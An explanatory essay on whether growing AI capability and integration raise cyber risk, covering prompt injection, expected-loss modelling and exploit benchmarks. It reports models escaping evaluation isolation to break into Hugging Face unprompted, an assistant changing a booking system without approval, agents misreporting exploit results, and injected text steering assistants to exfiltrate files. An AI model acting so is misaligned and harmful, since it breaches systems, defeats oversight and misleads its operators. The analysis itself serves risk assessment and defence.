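# Do more capable AI models raise the cybersecurity stakes as they are built into products?

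## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Cybersecurity is the work of keeping computers, networks and data safe from people who would read, change or disable them without permission. AI models, the large trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, can analyse and write software, which is a large part of what a skilled attacker does. Companies also connect these models to the email, files and internal systems that attackers want to reach. AI developers and government agencies have therefore warned, in several forms, that cyberattacks could do more harm as models become more capable and companies build them into more products.

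That claim is about both capability and integration. More capable models may help attackers find more flaws, work faster, or try things they lacked the skill for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber-offence risk similarly, covering both lower barriers to entry for malicious actors and greater impact from what they do. Integration gives attackers another target, because they can take over or misdirect a model that has access to a company's data, accounts and tools. The wider the model's access, the more they stand to gain.

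Either half of the claim could be true without the other. A very capable model used by criminals threatens even a firm that has never bought an AI product. A mediocre model with access to every mailbox in a company is a security risk even if it cannot find software flaws. Evidence for one half therefore does little to support the other, and the full claim needs evidence for both.

### The terms, through one office assistant

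A company might give its staff an AI assistant. If an employee asks it to find last year's catering contract and write to the caterer about renewing it, the assistant searches the shared files, opens the contract, drafts a message and sends it.

The model is the trained part, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a file on its own. The scaffold is the software around it that gives it instructions, runs a search or sends an email when the model's output calls for one, and feeds the result back in. A model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many such steps is an agent. Connecting it to the company's mail and files is integration. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, wrote with partner agencies abroad, makes a similar distinction between generative AI, which makes content for people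 to use, and agentic AI, which connects to other software and can plan and act without a person stepping in.

Permissions determine what an account or program may read, change or run. The assistant in the example might have permission to read the shared files but not the payroll folder, and to draft messages but not send them outside the company. These settings limit the damage it can do directly, however capable the model is, unless someone finds a way around them.

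A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the system should not allow. Suppose the company's file server has a bug that makes it send any document to anyone who submits a certain malformed request. The bug is a vulnerability, and a short program that sends the request and saves the response is an exploit. If the server's maker does not yet know about the bug or has not yet fixed it, the bug is a zero-day, and customers have no fix to install. Vulnerabilities can also come from settings. If somebody accidentally opened a payroll folder to all staff, the assistant may have access to it too.

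Assistants are also vulnerable because the material they read and the instructions they follow both reach the model as text. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in an email, document or web page so that the model follows it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email containing text that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

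### Misuse and compromise

A criminal misuses a model when she directs it at a victim, for example by using a chatbot to write an exploit for a company's file server. The company doesn't need to own any AI to be attacked this way. Compromise means taking over a model that the victim relies on, or the software around it. For example, a criminal might email the company's assistant hidden instructions that get it to forward the contracts folder. She may not need AI to do this. The Australian Signals Directorate uses a similar pairing when it warns that agentic AI can be "misused or misappropriated".

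The distinction matters mainly because different people can act against each threat. The model's developer can counter misuse by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious use and closing accounts, though these measures don't help much once an attacker runs a copy on her own machines. Preventing compromise depends largely on the company that bought the assistant and the supplier that built it, since they decide what it may access. The part of the claim about capability mostly concerns misuse, while the part about integration mostly concerns compromise. One attack can involve both, as when a criminal uses one model to write an email that takes over another.

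Some incidents involve no attacker. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that changed a gym-booking system, without approval, to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a far more serious case from July 2026. Models in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) has two headings for severe cyber harm, one for malicious users and one for a model's own unauthorised actions. Unauthorised actions are part of the stakes because they too result from a model's ability and access,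 but they are weak evidence of what criminals can do.

### How an intrusion proceeds

An intrusion usually goes through several stages. The attacker first has to get in, perhaps by running an exploit against a server that faces the internet, or with a stolen password or a phishing email. This often gives her an ordinary employee's account on one machine, which may have few permissions. She then tries to gain more, ideally those of an administrator ("root" on many systems). OpenAI reports an example of this second stage, in which Astra, its newest model at the time, combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an unprivileged user to root. From there the attacker moves between machines, using passwords and access she picks up on each, until she reaches the ones that matter. Finally, she copies the data out, encrypts it and demands a ransom, or destroys it.

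Real attacks skip stages and return to earlier ones, but most need more than one stage, and defenders have a chance to notice the attack at each. A model that excels at a single stage may therefore add less danger than its test score suggests. OpenAI reached a related conclusion after reviewing past incidents that had caused severe harm. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its coding models, reports that all of them required skill at finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden.

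Integration can shorten this sequence. The company's assistant is already inside the network, with an account and permission to read the files. An attacker who steers it with an email may reach the last stage without going through the others. How far she gets depends on what the assistant is allowed to read and whether it can send anything out.

### Who has made the claim

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) states the capability half of the claim clearly. It relies on results from capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and said it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability. The increase is large,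 but OpenAI cautioned two months later, in the system card, that such challenges test isolated skills along attack paths laid out in advance and do not measure the ability to run a realistic campaign.

"High" comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special protection. The rules concern "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations at scale. OpenAI says a model could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (decently protected) targets or both the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities of practical use to an attacker. OpenAI associates this level with the danger of more attacks of the kinds that already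 exist.

A model can also reach the Critical level in two ways. The first is to use tools to find zero-days and build working exploits of every severity level in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The second is to devise novel attack strategies and carry them out from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

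These thresholds are less precise than they look. In its December post, OpenAI described High as the ability to build working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The post is stricter than the formal definition on exploits, because the definition does not mention zero-days, but looser on intrusions, because the definition requires automation rather than assistance. Under the framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified what they must be. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* described Critical as meaning that OpenAI will never release a model, but the framework does not say that.

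OpenAI first treated a launch as High on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex under that classification as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, but OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was at that level. Outside testing suggests OpenAI had reason both to take the precaution and to remain unsure. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found GPT-5.3-Codex strong on narrow, well-defined tasks, but the model completed none of the longer scenarios in Irregular's own benchmark.

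A Critical designation came about seven months later. On 7 August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that level for the model it has since named GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, this time based on evidence that it had reached that level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Later designations may not mean quite the same thing, because the company was by then already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

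Governments have made the claim too. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) is a joint statement of 22 June by agency heads from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence as the Five Eyes alliance. It says that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. It also says of the arrival of models that would transform both attack and defence, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement is almost entirely about capability and gives no figures, so it is better evidence of what the agencies believe than of whether they are right. Most of its advice would have been sound before ChatGPT was released, including exposing fewer systems, installing repairs faster, restricting access and rehearsing for a breach.

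The integration half of the claim rests on other sources. On 1 May, several of the same agencies released guidance on agentic AI. In its notice of the release, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) said that organisations were increasingly integrating such systems into "mission-critical environments" and that the systems' autonomy and interconnectedness created new risks. A trade site reprinted the notice as *CISA, Partners Offer Agentic AI Adoption Guidance*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to introduce agents step by step and keep them to low-risk tasks.

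OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (13 February 2026) comes closest to joining the two halves of the claim. OpenAI wrote that "the security stakes change" as AI systems take on more complex tasks, especially those involving the web and connected apps. Lockdown Mode switches off or restricts many of those connections, so that a successful prompt injection has fewer ways to send data out. Because this setting removes features customers want, it is harder to explain as advertising than a warning that a model is dangerous. Such a warning also advertises the model's power, and OpenAI sells both the models and the defensive products.

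### What would count for and against it

The strongest evidence for the capability half of the claim would be attackers succeeding with a model where they would have failed with the other tools available. This difference is called uplift. A criminal using a chatbot to polish phishing emails is evidence that criminals use chatbots, but perhaps not of much uplift. OpenAI uses a version of this test in the framework, where a harm qualifies only if it could not be caused at that scale, at that cost or by those actors with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI. Models completing whole intrusions on networks with active defenders would also support this half of the claim.

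The capability half of the claim would be weaker if ordinary defences kept stopping the attacks that models make possible. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios in December 2025 that any defended environment would "pretty easily" catch the brute-force attacks that long-running models could mount. His colleague Sasha Baker raised a different difficulty, perhaps unintentionally. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes her as saying that malicious groups can do real harm with mid-tier models. If so, each new frontier model may add less to the danger than the claim implies, and the spread of older models may matter more.

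Evidence for the integration half of the claim would be attackers taking over built-in assistants and reaching data or accounts they could not otherwise have reached, with bigger losses where the assistant had wider permissions. Integration could expand without greater losses if companies kept permissions narrow or if more capable models proved much harder to trick. OpenAI has said it will remove its "Elevated Risk" label from a feature once security advances have reduced the risk enough for general use. Removals would be modest evidence against this half of the claim, though OpenAI would be assessing its own product.

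The overall claim could be false even if both halves are true, because defenders might gain more from the same models than attackers do. OpenAI argues that defenders currently have an advantage, possibly a temporary one. If losses from cyberattacks stayed flat for years while models improved and companies connected them to more systems, that would be strong evidence against the claim. A few flat months would be weak evidence, because attackers take time to adopt new tools and victims take time to discover breaches.

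Test results can overstate or understate what a model can do in the real world. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated networks that had no defenders to interrupt an attack and less clutter than a real network, and both differences make a model look more capable than it is. Yet after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's Greg Brockman conceded in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world.

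## How capability and integration combine in the expected loss

Capability and integration can each raise a company's losses separately, but they may also make each other worse. The reason is easiest to see in the company's expected yearly loss, which is the average it would lose over many years in the same conditions:

*expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

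More capable models mainly affect the number of attempted attacks and their chance of success. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model can help a person with an attack, or it can carry out the attack itself, in which case one person can run many attacks at once.

Integration mainly affects damage, which depends on the assistant's reach, meaning the systems and data an attacker can get at through it. It also raises the chance of success by adding a way in. If attempts through the company's file server and through its new assistant each have an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries both succeeds about 4% of the time. Capability can affect damage too, for example if a model helps an extortionist negotiate a larger ransom.

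### A worked example

Suppose a company faces 10 serious attacks a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and each successful attack costs it $5 million. Its expected loss is $1 million a year. These figures and all the others in the table are invented.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2% | $5 million | $1 million |
| More capable attackers | 20 | 4% | $5 million | $4 million |
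| Wider reach | 10 | 2% | $10 million | $2 million |
| Both | 20 | 4% | $10 million | $8 million |
| Both, with better defence | 20 | 2% | $10 million | $4 million |
| Both, with damage capped by permissions | 20 | 4% | $1 million | $0.8 million |

Doubling both the number of attempts and their success rate multiplies the expected loss by four, and doubling the damage as well multiplies it by eight. The assistant's wider reach costs the company an extra $1 million a year when attackers are weak, but an extra $4 million when they are more capable. An assistant can therefore become more expensive to own because attackers have better models, even if the assistant itself doesn't change. Evidence is needed to establish whether AI really doubles any of these numbers.

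Losses also vary widely from year to year, which the average doesn't show. If a company faces 10 independent attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, it has no successful attack in about 82% of years. With 20 attempts at 4%, its expected loss is four times as high, but it still avoids any loss in about 44% of years.

### What breaks the multiplication

The eightfold increase depends on defences staying the same. If the company uses similar models to find and repair its own flaws, and this brings the attackers' chance of success back down from 4% to 2%, its expected loss falls from $8 million to $4 million.

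Limiting the assistant's permissions can reduce the expected loss even further. If the assistant can read only files whose theft would cost $1 million, the expected loss is lower than it was at the start, despite more attempts and a higher chance of success. This only works for attacks that go through the assistant, because its permissions don't restrict an intruder who comes in through the file server.

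The additional attempts may also be less likely to succeed than the old ones. Suppose a model leads novices to make 10 more attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success. Attempts double from 10 to 20, but expected successes rise only from 0.2 to 0.25 a year. Applying the old 2% chance to all 20 attempts would give 0.4, which overstates the increase.

AI may not help with every step of an attack. A model might help a criminal break into a network quickly without making the victim any more likely to pay, which would limit what she gains from its help with the earlier steps.

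### Chained steps and retries

Most attacks need several steps to succeed, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on one simulated attack that has 32 steps. If every step must succeed and the attacker gets no retries, a model that is 95% reliable at each step would complete an attack of that length about 19% of the time (0.95³²), and a model that is 99% reliable would complete it about 72% of the time. The second model is nearly four times as likely to finish the attack, even though a test of single steps would show only a small difference between the two.

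One hard step can cancel most of this gain. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of 31 steps but only 10% of the time at the remaining one, it completes about 7% of attacks. Making it perfect at the other 31 steps would raise that only to 10%.

Retries help the attacker a lot. If each try at a step succeeds 95% of the time, and she can make a second, independent try when the first fails, the step fails only 0.25% of the time. She then completes all 32 steps about 92% of the time, compared with 19% without retries.

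In practice, retries usually help the attacker less. An exploit that failed because the company had already fixed the flaw will probably fail again, and each failure gives defenders a chance to detect the attack. If half of first failures get the attacker thrown out before she can retry, the 92% falls to about 43%. Detecting failed steps can therefore help defenders a lot, even if the model rarely fails.

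### What an attack costs, phase by phase

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main cybersecurity danger of frontier AI is that it could make the expensive phases of an attack cheap. In the formula, this would mainly raise the number of attempts. They propose tracking the change by repeatedly pricing a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation.

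To build the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other incidents. They chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as phases that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Ten offensive security experts at Google examined 13 damaging attacks, including Stuxnet (2010), classed as an attack on critical infrastructure, and the 2017 theft of data from Equifax. For each phase, the experts estimated how many days of work a median-skilled Google cyber expert would need without AI and how much the equipment would cost. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year.

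Weaponisation, which includes preparing the malware or exploit, took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, took about 19%. If a model did both at no cost, roughly 45% of the original cost would remain, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford a little over twice as many attacks. That would be a serious change, but much less than a collapse in costs.

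The cost estimates are fragile. For six of the 13 attacks, only one expert initially estimated the cost, although a second gave feedback. The average cost of the final phase, in which attackers carry out their aim, was $525,000, but it dropped to $16,500 when Rodriguez and colleagues left out just one case, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. They also chose attacks for their exceptional impact, and a criminal gang may work quite differently from a median Google expert. The figures are probably more useful for ranking the phases than for estimating what an attack would cost.

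Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag challenges that matched the bottlenecks. It solved 11, and they concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale. Later models have surpassed that result. The survey is less outdated because it covered attacks without AI, but it estimates only the attacker's costs, not victims' losses.

### Estimating the whole product

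*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly worldwide losses from nine kinds of attack, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. The invented example above covered only one company. For each kind of attack, the paper multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The project was led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management.

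They start with a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. One scenario concerns groups of about ten criminals who break into small and medium-sized companies through a flaw in an internet-facing program, then steal and encrypt data for ransom. Murray and colleagues put the most likely number of such groups at 10, each making 200 attempts a year. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and give each one a chance of success:

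- 60% for getting in
- 50% for running malicious code
- 70% for gaining higher permissions
- 65% for moving through the network
- 80% to 90% for each of five other steps

Multiplying these most likely values gives about a 6% chance that the attack works technically. Murray and colleagues assume that about 30% of such successes lead to a payment, so roughly 2% of attempts bring in money. On these numbers, AI that guaranteed the malicious code would run would double the chance of technical success. AI that guaranteed the data could be copied out would raise it by less than a fifth, because criminals already manage that step 85% of the time.

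To account for AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how the numbers would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two public tests. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, while BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The experts gave estimates, discussed them and then gave final ones. This took so much work that they covered only the ransomware scenario above. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce estimates in the role of five invented experts. The researchers then ran simulations that drew repeatedly from the estimates to produce a range of possible losses.

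With the best AI of autumn 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in amateur phishing. They fell in the other two, top-level state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might slow down or mislead these attackers. They also often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages, so the falls may be partly due to the method.

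Murray and colleagues also worked out how much each factor contributed. They used logarithms, which turn a product into a sum, so a doubling of one factor counts the same whatever the others do. In the invented example, attempts, chance and damage would each account for a third of the eightfold rise. No factor was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios, and damage per attack contributed in some of them. This is evidence, though only from estimates, that capability can affect every term in the formula.

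The estimates are very uncertain even without AI. Murray and colleagues put the number of ransomware groups between 1 and 40, and the attempts per group between 75 and 500. The two low figures together give 75 attempts a year worldwide, and the two high figures give 20,000. Part of the difficulty is that sources define an attempt differently. One industry count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would mean about 160,000 for each criminal involved, presumably because it includes every scan or phishing email. Murray and colleagues count only exploits launched against a chosen, vulnerable system, so multiplying the industry count by their chance of success would give an absurd number of victims.

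The estimates of AI's effect are even less reliable. In the ransomware scenario, where both methods can be compared, human experts estimated an increase in total risk that was in places more than ten times what simulated experts estimated. The two groups agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about quantities such as the number of attackers. Even if they had agreed, that wouldn't prove either group right, because nobody has data linking scores on these tests to real losses. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

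They also assume that safeguards do nothing to limit attackers' access to a model's abilities, and they leave out how defenders would respond. Both choices probably push the estimates up. Like Rodriguez and colleagues, they model only misuse. Neither project estimates how much more a victim would lose if it had connected an AI assistant to its systems, so their results include nothing comparable to the doubling of damage in the worked example.

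### Compared with what?

Even a perfect estimate of losses would not show how much AI had added. In the worked example, $1 million of the $8 million was there at the start. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the added part marginal risk: the extra risk compared with existing technology, other models or some other reference point. They wrote about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, but the idea applies to any model.

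In Kapoor and colleagues' method, the analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then sets out the existing risk and defences. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though that didn't make them wrong.

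Kapoor and colleagues used finding vulnerabilities as one of their examples. Attackers had long had automated tools for it, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. Models have improved so much since then that the finding is now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison with existing tools is still necessary.

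The choice of baseline can change the answer considerably. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, while Murray and colleagues use a world where AI can't solve even the easiest task they consider. Both baselines are suitable for judging whether AI as a whole has raised the risk. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs a more recent baseline, because attackers may already have something nearly as good. If earlier models had raised the company's expected loss from $1 million to $3 million, and the new one raised it to $4 million, AI would have added $3 million in total but the new model only $1 million.

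A company deciding whether to connect an assistant can't do much about the models attackers use, so its baseline should be its expected loss without the connection, given the attackers it faces now. In the worked example, connecting the assistant raises that loss by $4 million a year, which the company would have to weigh against the work the assistant saves. With narrower permissions, the increase might be far smaller.

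## Finding flaws and turning them into exploits

To break in through software, an attacker needs a flaw and a working exploit for it. Preparing the exploit was among the most expensive phases of the attacks that Rodriguez and colleagues priced. There is more evidence for this link than for most of the others, but AI developers produced much of it.

### From reading code to a working exploit

Finding a flaw starts with deciding where to look. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in Android phones and cloud servers, has more than 40 million lines of code, and an attacker can reach only a small part of them. A researcher picks out the parts that handle input from untrusted sources and reads them for possible flaws. She might suspect, for example, that a program uses a message length chosen by the sender without checking it.

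A researcher who suspects a flaw then has to confirm it. Many serious flaws let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. To confirm one of these, she feeds the program an input meant to trigger the flaw, and a checking tool reports any illegal access. An input that works is called a proof of concept, and often it only crashes the program. Because the check is automatic, a model can test its own guesses without a person. Logic flaws, such as a login page that someone can bypass, cause no crash and are harder to confirm this way.

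After finding a crash, an attacker still has to turn the stray memory read or write behind it into control over what the program does next. Modern systems make that difficult. They place code and data at random addresses, and they run risky programs in a sandbox, which cuts them off from the rest of the machine. One flaw often defeats only one of these defences, so the last stage is to combine several flaws. For example, an attacker might use one flaw to learn where things are in memory and a second to change them.

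In 2024 models could do the early stages some of the time. Many tests used short, isolated pieces of code, although Google's Big Sleep project was already giving a model a debugger and other tools for working on whole programs. A year later, models were finding flaws that mattered. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan found a zero-day in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server using OpenAI's o3 model without a scaffold. He chose the code, which he was already auditing, and o3 had no tools to run it. Building exploits came later still. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in many programs but almost never exploited them unaided in Anthropic's tests of its model. The best models can now do every stage, including the combining, though they still fail on many targets.

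### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the simple scaffold the company used to test it. Testers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked whether each report was real and important.

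Anthropic says this produced thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

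The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that let a stranger on the internet take full control of certain file servers. No person helped after the initial request. The defences that normally stop this kind of attack did not cover that piece of code, which made the flaw easier to exploit.

Carlini and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. These are counts of successful attempts, not separate flaws. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, so the exploits alone would not have taken over a user's computer.

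After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them. Its successful Linux exploits all required the attacker to have an account on the machine. It also failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports. The fingerprints can later prove that Anthropic held those reports in April, but not that their contents are correct. Contractors who reviewed 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic sends its reviewers the most severe findings first, so that rate may not hold for the thousands of findings they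 hadn't seen.

### Tests on known flaws

Tests on already fixed flaws are easier to compare. ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 along with the fix, which shows where the flaw is, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. A program scores the model's progress through 16 capabilities, up to running arbitrary code in the V8 process. The program repeats the harder checks with memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by reusing an address that worked once.

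All the models could reach or trigger the flaws, but Mythos Preview was far ahead in turning them into exploits. It achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41. No other model did so in the standard scaffold, though one other entry did so on two using a proprietary scaffold. Anthropic, whose staff wrote this account, ran its own models, and the benchmark's makers verified the results. Bugcrowd concluded that publicly available models were useful to skilled researchers but couldn't replace elite exploit developers.

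That lead ended on 1 September, a little over three months after Anthropic published those results, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included the flaws used in ExploitBench, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August. On this test, Astra achieved code execution much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days. Memorised answers can't explain the zero-days, although OpenAI both wrote and ran the second test.

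ExploitGym is a broader test and harder to complete. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and three other institutions, with contributions from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, built it from 898 flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel that have since been fixed. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. *ExploitGym* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, or about 17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. The main runs had security defences and the developers' safeguards switched off. Success rates were lower with common defences on, but the paper still describes them as "non-trivial".

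OpenAI has since reported a score of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, and 32.1% for the model it replaced. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that independent verification is limited. OpenAI may also have run the test under different conditions from the original, so the rise from 17% is only a rough guide to progress. Even with a working trigger to start from, the specialised model fails on about half the flaws.

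### Astra on real systems

A better test is whether a model can attack current products when nobody tells it where the flaw is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports such a test, run by Irregular with OpenAI. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite sets goals on real software and devices, with no planted flaws or prepared route. Some tasks require finding a new vulnerability, while others involve exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration. Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

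| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's difficulty labels were not very accurate predictions of what a model would find difficult. Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on everything below Elite. The overall increase doesn't depend on these labels.

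Astra's discoveries included a zero-day in a widely used database system, which let someone with network access to the server run commands on it. Astra also got code running inside a common browser, but again with the sandbox off. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems but that its successes "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets."

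This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says that in expert-led assessments, Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI counted that result, and a similar one on a hardened operating system, as evidence that the model had reached the Critical level. Both accounts could be true, since the targets may have differed or OpenAI's experts may have given the model more time or better direction. "Hardened" also has no agreed meaning, which is a problem because OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on it. Irregular's result at least suggests that Astra doesn't reliably defeat strong defences.

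### The Linux kernel run

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran a series of agents on the latest Linux kernel, using the model it released to vetted customers three weeks later as GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes each stage of the run. The first agents selected the security-relevant code that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the total. Others read that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third group triggered 1,724 of them, or 75%, on isolated virtual machines. The last group wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access, based on 948 separate flaws.

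OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of using the model at $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. These figures exclude the pay of the people who built the system and reviewed its output.

Only 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, according to International Business Times. All of them require an account on the machine, so they help an intruder only after she has got in some other way. The agents' own reports were not fully reliable. In an early run they claimed 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of these had reached root through a different zero-day from the one assigned. An attacker wouldn't care about that mistake, but it matters to anyone counting flaws or checking whether a repair works.

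The target machines ran a standard desktop system. OpenAI also tested the agents on an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, a reward programme that uses a hardened kernel with less code exposed. The agents built 21 root exploits there for about $33,000. Hardening greatly reduced the number of exploits but did not much raise the cost of each, which was about $1,570. The real programme had accepted 26 confirmed zero-day exploits of this kind in 2026.

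Developers outside OpenAI confirmed some of the flaws. Kernel maintainers had fixed 61 of them in the main version of Linux by the time OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis. Mozilla rated 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in its Firefox browser as high severity. It has since fixed them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*. Maintainers' acceptance is good evidence that a flaw is real, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's exploit would work on a machine set up differently.

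### Model or scaffold

All of these results except Heelan's came from a model inside a scaffold. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that people wrongly credit the model with what the whole system achieves. To show this, they wrote a small program with nine planted flaws and built a scaffold around a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop. The full system found all nine flaws. When they removed the hand-made parts, including a search for suspicious code patterns and a prepared set of inputs likely to cause crashes, the model triggered none of the flaws and identified the right line for two.

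The experiment shows how misleading a combined score can be, but it can't show how much a large model contributes, because Riegler and colleagues never varied the size of the model. They had also adjusted the scaffold repeatedly against the same nine flaws, and one early version got a perfect score by reading the answers from comments in the code. They acknowledge that the result may not generalise.

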